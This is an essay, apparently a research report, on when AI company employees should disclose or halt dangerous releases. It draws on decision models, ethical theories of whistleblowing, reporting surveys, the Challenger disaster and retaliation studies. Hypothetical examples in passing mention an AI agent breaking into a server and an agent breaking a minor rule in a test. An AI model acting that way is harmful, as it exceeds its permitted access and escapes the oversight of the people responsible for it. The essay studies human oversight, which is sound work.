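Giving too little weight to one's own evidence can harm the group as well as the individual. In the model in *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023), people repeatedly revise their opinions after hearing one another's, with some noise in what they hear. If everyone ignores their own original evidence, opinions keep drifting further from the truth. Following Bostrom and colleagues' slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought," avoids this problem. An employee who favors disclosure can tell everyone before a vote that she thinks they are wrong, then defer to the result if they vote against it.

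Armstrong asks how often the curse matters, since many institutions already correct for it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug through computer screening should pass it on even if the screening also flagged possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. An internal report is similar, provided that someone competent checks it before anything drastic happens. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where society has no such checks, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

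### When any one person can veto

The unilateralist's curse reverses when everyone has to agree, and good acts are blocked too often. Suppose an act has a true value of +1 and any of ten people can block it. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is an 82% chance that someone blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) reaches a similar result, in which a proposer who needs several people to accept a project has to convince whoever is hardest to persuade.

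An AI company that lets any of ten reviewers cancel a release would cancel too many good ones, and a company that lets any of ten managers approve a release would approve too many bad ones. The company can reduce the first problem by making vetoes temporary. If a reviewer can stop a release only until a test comes back, a mistaken veto delays the release by a few days. A mistaken release of model weights is permanent, so there is a reasonable case for letting many people pause a release and few people approve one.

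Keeping a danger secret also requires unanimity. If ten people know about it, the company can keep it quiet only as long as all ten stay silent.

### Too little action or too much?

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that groups will do too little, and the unilateralist's curse predicts that they will do too much. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that everyone knows the act is good but whoever does it suffers a personal loss, while the unilateralist's curse assumes no personal loss but leaves everyone unsure whether the act is good. An employee with evidence about an AI system usually faces both a personal loss and uncertainty about whether acting is good.

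In the model of one person's choice, an employee speaks only if her estimate of the net public gain exceeds a threshold, rC/a, which is her expected personal loss divided by the weight she gives to other people. The table shows how different thresholds affect a harmful disclosure (true value −1) and a helpful one (true value +1) when estimates have a standard error of 1.

| Bar | One person makes a harmful disclosure | One person makes a helpful disclosure | At least one of ten makes a harmful disclosure | At least one of ten makes a helpful disclosure |
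|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 82% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 21% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 16% | 1% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 2% | 0.03% | 21% |

Some personal risk is useful when ten people know about a problem, because it makes them roughly as cautious as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. At a bar of 1, the group hardly ever misses a helpful disclosure, but at a bar of 3 it stays silent about four times in five when it should speak. The same bars are much worse when only one person knows, because nobody else can disclose the problem if she stays silent. The table also overstates how well large groups do, since it leaves out the temptation to let a colleague go first.

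Noisy judgement is a reason to wait. When disclosure carries no personal risk, halving the standard error of each person's judgement cuts the chance that at least one of ten people makes a harmful disclosure from 82% to 21%. Clear evidence therefore makes it safer to act alone, and an engineer with a log of an agent breaking into a server needs less restraint than one with a theory about what a future model might do. Shared information can reduce everyone's errors, but if it is misleading, a vote no longer protects against a harmful disclosure.

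The bar for external disclosure by AI staff is probably too high. If the employee in the example faces a 60% chance of retaliation that would cost her $20 million, and she gives others' interests 10% of the weight she gives her own, she would need to expect a net public gain of $120 million before she spoke. For acts with little personal risk, such as an anonymous leak, the unilateralist's curse is the greater worry. A manager who earns a bonus for a release has a bar below zero. With a bar of −1, the manager would approve a release with a true value of −1 half the time.

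### Steps that leave a way back

Before disclosing a problem or halting a system, an employee can often take a smaller step, such as asking for one more test, writing an internal report, or proposing a pause with an end date. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The pause didn't commit anyone to giving up the research, and the scientists used the time to settle their safety question.

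Asking for a confidential second opinion is a smaller step still. Suppose a colleague is as reliable as the imperfect test described earlier, missing 10% of real problems and wrongly confirming 20% of imaginary ones. If he answers within a day and the chance of prevention stays at 10%, consulting him raises the expected public value from $23 million to $25.6 million. If he takes so long that the chance falls to 9%, the gain disappears. She should decide in advance how long she will wait and what she will do if no answer comes.

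A second opinion also weakens the curse. If each of the ten people acts only when an independent adviser agrees, the chance of a harmful disclosure falls from 82% to under a quarter, and they still make almost every helpful one. A colleague who read the same log and sat in the same meetings is less independent and may well repeat the same mistake. Someone outside the team would be a better check, but may be harder to consult without breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

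## When is there a duty to speak or to stop?

An employee who has promised confidentiality needs a good reason to break that promise, even to ask for an outsider's opinion. Philosophers disagree about how serious a danger must be before she may speak, and about when she has a duty to.

An engineer helped build an AI system that her company will release in three weeks. Based on test results that she and several colleagues have seen, she believes there is a 10% chance that the release will let criminals shut down hospital computers and that patients will die as a result. Her manager has read the results and wants to go ahead. The company is not breaking any law, and she promised to keep its information confidential when she joined.

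### The case for confidentiality

Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, writes that scholars broadly agree that unauthorised disclosure is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning it is wrong unless something more important outweighs it. He is writing about classified government documents, but some of his reasons also apply to a company. The engineer promised confidentiality, and her employer let her see the results partly because of that promise. Disclosure can also endanger the public. A newspaper article explaining how the system helps attackers would be useful to criminals even if the company cancelled the release.

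Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, set out and dispute the political theorist Rahul Sagar's fuller case for secrecy. One of Sagar's arguments is that a government can't function unless its members are loyal and trust one another. Something similar is true of an AI company. Engineers write frank notes about failures because they don't expect the press to publish them. After a leak, managers may show test results to fewer people, leaving fewer who could notice the next danger.

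Sagar also argues that someone who leaks a secret seldom knows the whole context. In the engineer's case, another team may already have fixed the weakness, or criminals may have a free tool that does the same thing. If she is wrong and has named the manager who approved the release, he could lose his reputation over a sound decision. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an internal report can correct a misunderstanding without the reputational risk of going public.

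Kumar and Santoro reply that everyone who decides under uncertainty lacks some information, so Sagar's standard would rule out every disclosure. That seems right, but his arguments still affect what a person should reveal and to whom. For example, she could tell a regulator about the danger and leave out the method.

The philosopher Ronald Duska would give loyalty no weight here. He argues, according to Oxford University Press's summary, that a company isn't the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. Even so, the engineer may owe something to the colleagues whose frank notes she would be passing on.

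### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes. An engineer may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

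She *must* go public if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

The invented case may not meet the first condition, because the release probably won't do any harm. If De George meant only certain harm, the engineer is never permitted to speak out. It makes more sense to count a 10% chance of many deaths as serious harm. She is then permitted to go public once the board has turned her down, though reaching that point could take longer than three weeks. A version of the test taught at TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, requires only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger.

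She almost certainly has no duty to go public, because she can hardly have strong evidence beforehand that publicity will work. De George's 1990 version, summarised in *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, requires only a reasonable chance of success. She might meet that standard if, say, a regulator were already asking about the system.

De George's list makes good evidence a condition only for a duty to go public, so an engineer whose evidence would convince nobody is still permitted to do so after the board has heard her. That is too permissive for anyone worried about false alarms.

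### Davis and complicity

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory bases the duty on preventing harm at a bearable personal sacrifice, but that in fact whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm and usually suffer harm themselves. Martin and Rifkin (2004), in *The Dynamics of Employee Dissent*, likewise describe whistleblowing as rarely successful and usually disastrous for the whistleblower. The record may make outcomes look somewhat worse than they are, since people whose employers fix the problem promptly have little reason to seek help or publicity.

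Some whistleblowers speak out when there is no harm left to prevent. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly opposed the 1986 launch, and after the shuttle exploded and killed its crew, he testified to a presidential commission. Thiokol treated him as a traitor and eventually put him on permanent leave, according to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*.

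Davis therefore based the duty on complicity in wrongdoing. According to CIO Wiki's summary of his view, an employee must speak publicly when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it if she stays silent. This could explain why Boisjoly had a duty to testify even though it was too late to save the astronauts. By staying silent, he might have helped his employer mislead the investigation.

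On this view, the engineer's work is in the product, so she must disclose if the release is seriously wrong, even if disclosure will probably fail. Personal risk is also a weaker excuse for her than for a bystander, since she would be helping to cause the harm.

Defenders of the standard theory say that Davis misread both the theory and the Challenger case. They have a point about failure, because De George said when whistleblowers have a duty, and it is no contradiction if few of them have one. Davis's own theory also has a loophole, since the engineer could escape the duty by moving to another team while the release went ahead unchanged. Some philosophers would close the loophole by treating silence as complicity. On their view, a lecturer who knows that a colleague is harassing students and doesn't report it shares in the wrong, even without having helped to commit it.

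### Bok, and Kumar and Santoro

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) stresses that whistleblowers sound the alarm from inside the organisation they work for. She argues that dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation make the act painful. An engineer can use each of these as a check. Before dissenting, she should make sure she has understood the results. The breach of loyalty is a reason to try other routes first, although Bok would let her skip them if there is no time or the company would silence her. Because an accusation can ruin someone, she should describe the danger without blaming her manager for more than he did.

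Bok also holds that some dangers are so great that anyone able to warn of them has a prima facie obligation to do so, meaning an obligation that holds unless there is a stronger reason against it. The engineer should therefore press her concern inside the company now, and may take it outside the company if nobody deals with it before the release. Bok leaves her to judge whether a 10% chance is great enough to create this obligation.

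Kumar and Santoro wrote about government secrets, but their conditions are easy to apply to AI. A discloser should tell the audience as much as is relevant, say nothing she knows to be false, and have adequate evidence for what she reveals. The engineer would have to tell people that the chance of harm is 10%, not that the release will kill patients. These conditions fill the gap in De George's list.

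They also require the right intent, and propose a "harm test" for it. A disclosure has a presumption in its favour when the discloser expects to lose more from it than she gains. The engineer passes easily, since she could lose her job and her shares. Someone with a grudge can also pass, which matters because many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases had mixed motives. But the test can't be a strict requirement, because a law that protected or rewarded whistleblowers would then make their disclosures harder to defend.

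Finally, the disclosure has to serve the public interest by revealing an injustice or a violation of rights that its victims don't know about. Kumar and Santoro think disclosure becomes a duty when nobody else has the information. They presumably don't count the people responsible, since otherwise the engineer could end her duty by telling the board.

The table shows when the engineer *must* disclose, assuming that the board has turned her down, her evidence is convincing, and exposing strangers to this risk is seriously wrong. Where the answer is no, De George would still permit her to disclose, as would Kumar and Santoro.

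| Situation | De George | Davis | Kumar and Santoro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | No | Yes | No |
| Publicity would almost certainly stop the release | Yes | Yes | No |
| She works on a different product | No | No | No |
| None of her colleagues has seen the results | No | Yes | Yes |

For De George, the duty depends on whether disclosure will work; for Davis, on the engineer's own part in the release; and for Kumar and Santoro, on who else knows. Kumar and Santoro's condition is hard to defend because it removes the duty as soon as a few colleagues learn of the danger, which is when the volunteer's dilemma makes silence more likely.

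These arguments also depend on the risk being seriously wrong. If it isn't, the engineer has no duty on Davis's account and no injustice to reveal on Kumar and Santoro's. A legal act can wrong people. If a builder sells flats that he knows have a 10% chance of collapsing, the buyers have a complaint even if the building stands for a century. The hospital patients haven't agreed to the risk either. But the release may also do a lot of good, and a competent colleague may put the chance of harm at 1%, so the engineer can't rely on her own estimate alone to decide whether the company is doing wrong.

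### How much sacrifice?

Kumar and Santoro quote De George as saying that people should prevent serious harm if they can do so "with little cost to themselves", a condition whistleblowing rarely meets. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether the personal risks make it supererogatory (good but beyond the call of duty). *Whistle-blowing and morality* argues that whistleblowing can't be both mandatory and heroic. The two may be compatible, since people call firefighters heroes for doing their jobs, although firefighters know about the danger when they sign up and their employers train them for it.

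Engineers' professional bodies don't settle when there is a duty to speak or to stop. Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers* notes that most of their codes treat public safety as "paramount". Yet in Case 82-5, which concerned wasteful spending rather than danger, the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers left whistleblowing to the engineer's conscience and warned that the engineer could lose their job over it.

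Catholic Bridge's *Difficult Moral Questions* considers a man with a family who fears that an unsafe aircraft will be certified. It advises him to weigh the chance of saving lives against the harm to his family, and then apply the Golden Rule. If fairness requires him to act, doing so is a duty rather than heroism. The engineer could ask what she would want from someone in her job if she were a patient in one of the hospitals. She might forgive someone who stayed silent to avoid deportation, but not someone who did so to keep a bonus. Two engineers with the same evidence can therefore have different duties, depending on what each would lose by speaking.

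Serious personal risk is a better excuse for avoiding publicity than for saying nothing. If a public statement would ruin an engineer, she can still write to the board or contact a regulator in confidence. Kumar and Santoro defend anonymous disclosure because they think it is unfair to demand public disclosure from people who have no protection.

### Resigning or staying

If the engineer resigns before the release, she stops contributing to it. Her duty may then end under Davis's account because, as CIO Wiki notes, only a current insider can blow the whistle in his sense. That is hard to accept, since her code is still in the product, the patients are in as much danger as before, and the company has lost a critic.

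Complicity also comes in degrees. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* uses a scheme by the philosophers Lepora and Goodin, in which a person's share of the blame depends partly on how central her contribution was and whether she can reverse it. If the engineer wrote the feature that makes the attacks possible, her contribution was central and she can't undo it by leaving, so she has more reason to speak out when she goes than a colleague who translated the menus. On De George's view, which focuses on preventing harm, leaving quietly achieves almost nothing.

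Staying can be the better choice. Suppose she has a 10% chance of delaying the release if she stays and argues, and a 3% chance if she resigns and speaks publicly. The patients are then better off if she stays, as long as her work doesn't add to the danger. But her salary and unvested shares would tempt her to stay even if the two figures were reversed, so she should distrust her own estimates.

An engineer's influence is a reason to stay only if she uses it. If she has objected in writing, asked for a particular test and got it, she has some evidence that staying works. If she has kept quiet for a year to protect her influence, or can't name anything that would make her leave, she is making an excuse. It may be true that a less careful person would replace her, but everyone on the team could say the same, and it would excuse almost any work. She could also stay but refuse to work on the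 release, which would end her contribution to it and still let her raise objections inside the company.

### Directors and officials

Engineers may not have special duties. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), a reply to De George, argues that they have the same responsibilities as any employee in a similar position. A director's situation is different because an engineer can do part of her duty by passing a warning up to the board, but a director who receives it has to decide what to do. The director's vote also contributes more directly to the release than most engineers' work does.

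A director can't easily plead ignorance either. In Lepora and Goodin's scheme, people can be complicit if they are to blame for not knowing, and asking questions is a large part of a director's job. Whatever the law requires of her, the director in the invented case should at least read the test results and vote for a delay until someone has explained them. If she loses the vote, she has less reason than the engineer to go public, because she has been heard and had a vote, and because directors need to speak frankly to one another. She has much more reason to do so if the majority is deceiving the public about the danger.

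An official with the legal power to halt the release fails at her job if the facts meet the legal test and she does nothing. Her duty to act doesn't depend on a theory of whistleblowing. If her own agency is hiding a danger, she is in much the same position as the engineer. In *Obligatory whistleblowing*, Boot (2019) bases civil servants' duty to disclose government wrongdoing on complicity.

An official's duty is less clear if the risk is legal and she has no power to stop it. Boot says the most common objection to leaking state secrets is that the leaker makes a decision that belongs to elected representatives. This objection is weak against the engineer, since nobody elected the executives who are keeping the results secret. It is much stronger against an official who stretches her powers to block a lawful release because she personally thinks a 10% risk is too high. She can instead ask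 legislators for the power to stop it and explain why three weeks may be too late.

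## Why do most people who see a problem stay silent, and what happens to those who speak?

The engineer with the hospital problem has colleagues who have seen the same test results. Surveys suggest that about half of people in their position tell someone who can act, but the results vary widely, and in some surveys most people speak up.

### How many people report what they see

The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) describes a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. A quarter knew of misconduct in the past year, and 64% of that group had raised a concern. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries, and in the median country 72% of those who saw misconduct reported it. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical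 Behavior*, which uses data from the polling company Gallup, gives a much lower share of 40%.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as reporting. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears US federal employees' appeals against their agencies, used a 2010 survey of more than 40,000 of those employees. Of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity, 35% said they had not reported it. The other 65% may include people who told only a friend, a relative or a co-worker, because the survey's possible answers included these.

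Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, used the same survey but counted only people who had told someone able to act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a member of Congress. On that count, 1,764 of 3,770 observers (47%) spoke up. Only 359 of them used an outside channel, and 272 of those also reported internally. The 42,000 employees in Chicago Booth's summary of this analysis include people who saw nothing wrong, and excluding them leaves the 3,770. Most of the wrongdoing was waste, and fewer than one observer in twenty had seen a danger to public health or safety, so the figures are a loose guide to what people do about danger.

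Board members may be more likely than employees to stay silent about misconduct. In the *Global Integrity Report* from the accounting firm EY, 43% of board members said they had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, compared with 19% of employees. EY surveyed 5,464 people in 53 countries and territories, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Board members may hear of more problems than most employees do, which gives them more chances to stay silent. Even so, an employee who takes a warning to the board can't assume that its members will pass it on.

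### What people expect to do

In 2020, nine in ten employees told Gallup they would report unethical behaviour if they saw it. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compared predictions like these with what people did in an experiment at a university in Amsterdam.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter met 149 students one at a time and asked each to name some fellow students, then to help recruit them for a study of sensory deprivation. He said that everyone in an earlier version had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had carried on when two people asked him to stop. The student had to write these fellow students an enthusiastic message on a computer, using words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the bad effects. The room also had a mailbox and forms from a university committee that was deciding whether to allow the study. The experimenter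 then left for seven minutes, and the student could use that time to object anonymously by posting a form.

The researchers described all this to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what an average student would do.

| | Comply | Refuse | Report to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What students expected of themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What they expected of an average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
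| What participants did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Of the 14 students who reported the experimenter, nine also wrote the message. No one's career was at stake and the forms were anonymous, so fear of retaliation can't explain much of the silence. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of six personality traits, but with only 14 reporters, the researchers could easily have missed a difference. An employee's certainty that she would speak up is about as reliable as the predictions of the students who read the description.

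*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in all, to compare what predicts the intention to report wrongdoing with what predicts actual reporting. The characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to what people said they would do than to what they did. Studies of imagined cases are therefore likely to exaggerate how much any one factor matters.

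Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, objects that researchers keep repeating this worry about imagined cases without testing it and have made little progress on it since 2005. The Amsterdam experiment involved an unusual request from a stranger, so the gap may well be smaller in workplaces, but Gallup's figures of 90% and 40% suggest that it is still large.

### Waiting for someone else

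The volunteer's dilemma assumes that people lose something by acting, but psychologists have found that people in groups also hold back when they would lose almost nothing. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, and one of the voices, a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each listener felt only part of the duty to help.

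In another of their experiments, smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who sat alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two actors ignored the smoke. People seem to have taken the actors' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. This second effect may matter more for AI staff, because the signs of trouble are often ambiguous. An engineer who sees an odd log may conclude that it is harmless because three colleagues have read it without complaint, even if each of them stayed quiet for the same reason.

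People are also more likely to object when they see others object. In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) repeated the sensory deprivation request with students in Palermo, 100 in each version. Of the students who were on their own, 21% refused to write the message. When two actors posing as students objected aloud and refused, 76% of the real participants refused. When the experimenter only mentioned that the previous student had refused, 26% did, which was not significantly different from 21%.

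Some of the 76% who refused had no moral objection. One participant said they would have written the message if the two women had not opposed it. In another version, the experimenter also wanted the student to attend a series of long meetings, and 59% refused, at least one of them because of the meetings. People evidently do the right thing for various reasons, and a colleague who objects in the room gives them a reason that a report of a distant objector does not.

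### Loyalty against fairness

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argue that a potential whistleblower has to choose between two values most people hold, fairness (treating everyone by the same rules) and loyalty (favouring one's own group). They tested this in five studies with people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs.

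In the first study, 83 people said how likely they would be to report offences ranging from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report, though the correlation was modest (0.28). The researchers then tried to shift these priorities by having 142 people write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 after the essays on justice and 4.47 after those on loyalty. A repeat with 151 people found a somewhat smaller difference, 4.67 against 4.30. The essays had the largest effect when the offender was a relative or friend, and almost none when the offender was a stranger.

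Another 135 people recalled a time when they could have reported someone they knew. Those asked about a case they had reported rated the influence of fairness at 8.0 out of 10 and of loyalty at 4.7, while those asked about a case they had not reported rated them at 4.5 and 7.6. People may revise their reasons afterwards, so the last study is more convincing. In it, 157 workers wrote an essay on fairness or loyalty among workers in the marketplace, then saw a sloppy piece of work by a supposed previous worker and could recommend banning that person. The fairness group scored 4.36 on a seven-point measure of reporting and the loyalty group 3.72. But these workers had nothing to lose by reporting a stranger, whereas an AI researcher would be reporting colleagues she sees every day.

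In the federal survey, Dungan and colleagues found that the odds of reporting rose by 32% for each extra point on a five-point scale of concern for people outside the organisation. The odds fell by about 12% for each extra point on a four-point scale of worry about harming the organisation or relationships with colleagues. After allowing for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was, the researchers found that the effect of this worry was only borderline significant, while concern for others still mattered. Everyone answered after deciding whether to report, so some may have adjusted their values to fit what they had done.

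Closeness to the offender doesn't always discourage people from reporting, either. The meta-analysis of 26 samples found, surprisingly, that people said they were more willing to report someone close to them. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) question the contrast between loyalty and fairness, since a whistleblower may also be choosing between loyalties. They found that how abstractly people think about a situation affects whether they report, apparently because it changes which group they identify with. A researcher may keep quiet about a dangerous model when she thinks of her team, but feel that loyalty requires her to speak when she thinks of her profession.

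### Futility and fear

Employees who stay silent are as likely to say that reporting is pointless as that it is dangerous. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 34% of those who had not spoken up feared for their jobs, and 34% expected their employer to take no corrective action. Federal employees told the Merit Systems Protection Board that whether their agency would act on a report mattered more than any unpleasant consequence for themselves. Wetherell and Pendell found that the reporting rate was 24 percentage points higher among employees who strongly agreed that their employer would do what was right. Causation could run both ways, because people whose reports led to action have reason to trust their employer.

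It is hard to measure how much fear keeps people silent. Almost a third of the people in EY's survey said they feared for their personal safety if they spoke up, according to Insurance Journal. In the federal data, however, fear of reprisal predicted only what people said they would do, not whether they had reported. Perhaps people give fear as a respectable reason for a silence that has other causes. Or some people may have become more afraid because they suffered for reporting, which would hide the effect of fear in a survey taken afterwards. The employees who put the most weight on anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported, so protection may still matter.

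Doubt about the evidence also kept federal employees quiet, and it is probably a bigger obstacle in AI, where people often fear a harm that has not happened yet. The Psychologist, summarising work by Miceli and colleagues, suggests that employers tell staff what counts as enough evidence to speak out. An AI company could do this by listing the kinds of test result that staff should always report, so they would not have to judge whether a result is serious enough.

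### How a warning sign becomes normal

People also stay silent because they have stopped seeing a problem as a problem. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose launch Roger Boisjoly opposed.

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that the gas had eaten into one of them, which the design did not allow for. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol, Boisjoly's employer, studied the damage and calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than this and still seal. Each joint also had a second ring as a backup, so they judged the risk acceptable and the shuttle kept flying. Later flights came back with more damage, but each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement.

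In January 1985 a shuttle took off after a cold spell, with its joints at 53°F (12°C). The returned boosters showed the worst leakage yet past a first ring. Boisjoly suspected that cold had stiffened the rubber. That July he warned Thiokol's management in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company had a team working on the joint, but he complained that the team lacked people and support.

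On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the Challenger launch site was well below freezing. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, which had a weakness because one flight with damaged O-rings had launched at 75°F. The engineers had compared only the flights with damage. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident later included the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer launches.

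Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for a delay, and then a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly testified that he had left the meeting feeling defeated but believing he had done all he could.

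After studying documents from the years before the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed the rules. She rejected the common account that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She attributed the decision to a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which engineers and managers together came to treat damaged rings as normal over several years. Each decision was a small step from the one before and became the precedent for the next. Contractors normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but by 1986 Thiokol's engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they didn't have the data to do so.

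Vaughan's account explains the five years before the launch better than the last evening, when several engineers said they no longer accepted the risk and their managers overruled them under pressure from a customer. But it does explain why those managers could do so without feeling reckless. An AI company could drift in the same way if its staff see an agent break a minor rule in a test, find a reason why it did no harm, and use that judgement as the baseline for the next test. This could happen without anyone hiding anything, and an internal hotline would be little help because staff would see nothing to report.

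### What happened to 30 well-known whistleblowers

Boisjoly's treatment at Thiokol was typical for a famous whistleblower. In March 2026 Beri and Baker published a study of 30 famous whistleblowers to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew the cases at random from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. For each case they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and 73% took place in the United States.

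Many of the results are ranges because the records of some cases are incomplete. At least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, and the evidence on three others is unclear, so the true share is between 57% and 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | at least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Reported inside the organisation first | 50% |
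| Made their last report to an outsider | at least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| of which harassment | 27–37% |
| of which unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| of which death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

The typical whistleblower was about 45, well educated, and either an executive or in the middle ranks of an organisation with more than 10,000 employees. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. The wrongdoing was usually still going on, and its median length was three years in cases where the end date is known. Almost all the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, but an AI researcher worried about a model's future behaviour may not have that understanding.

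Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker were surprised that so few had tried. They think distress may have affected people's judgement, and that anonymous cases are less likely to become famous.

Beri and Baker's sample has a larger problem of the same kind, since it contains only well-known cases in which the report succeeded. Retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, so the 57–67% retaliation rate is probably too high for whistleblowers in general. The high rate of moral motives could also reflect how whistleblowers prefer to describe their motives to reporters. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at what each person stood to gain.

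Less famous whistleblowers describe similar motives. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies. All of them had brought lawsuits that could earn them 15–25% of the money recovered, yet the motives they gave most often were integrity, justice and altruism. Of the 22 who worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the matter internally. Half of the 26 reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. These people had also gone as far as a lawsuit, so their experiences are also a poor guide to what happens to someone who emails a manager.

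### What happens to most people who report

Broad surveys find less retaliation. In the federal survey, 43% of the employees who reported wrongdoing said others had identified them as the source. Of these, 22% said they had suffered a reprisal, 13% said they had received a threat, 44% said nothing had happened to them, and 7% said management had given them credit. Roughly 9% of all who reported wrongdoing were therefore both identified and punished.

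That figure may be too low. When the Merit Systems Protection Board asked in a different way whether people had experienced a reprisal or a threat of one in the past year, 36% said yes. The survey also left out people who had lost their jobs and not found another in government. Among the roughly 400 employees who described a reprisal or a threat, 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them, 54% said someone had harassed or intimidated them verbally, and only 9% said they had been fired. The board also asked agencies' inspectors general, who receive reports of wrongdoing, what they would advise someone they cared about deeply. Many would encourage the person to report, but most added a warning about the consequences.

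Surveys of US companies by the organisation now called the Ethics & Compliance Initiative show a steep rise in retaliation against people who report misconduct. IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012) gives rates of 15% and, two years later, 22%. The Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) puts the rate at 44%, and its *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives 49% for 2023. The organisation has changed its questions, so part of the rise may not be real. It has also published different figures for the same year: in 2018 it said that 69% of people who observed misconduct in 2017 had reported it, and in 2025 it said 75%.

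All these numbers reflect what employees believed had happened to them, and a manager might describe the same events as a fair response to poor work. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative has found that retaliation usually begins within three weeks of a report, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

The model of one person's choice depends heavily on the retaliation rate it uses. At 60%, the employee in the first example would speak only if she gave strangers' losses at least 5% of the weight of her own. The federal rate for people identified as the source is 22%, which lowers that threshold to 2%. Neither rate comes from AI companies. An internal report about a test result is probably more like the federal cases, while an accusation in a newspaper is probably more like Beri and Baker's cases.

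### Does speaking up work?

Stubben and Welch (2020) used records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for many large US employers, to compare the number of internal reports at each company with its later legal troubles. Companies whose staff used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid out less.

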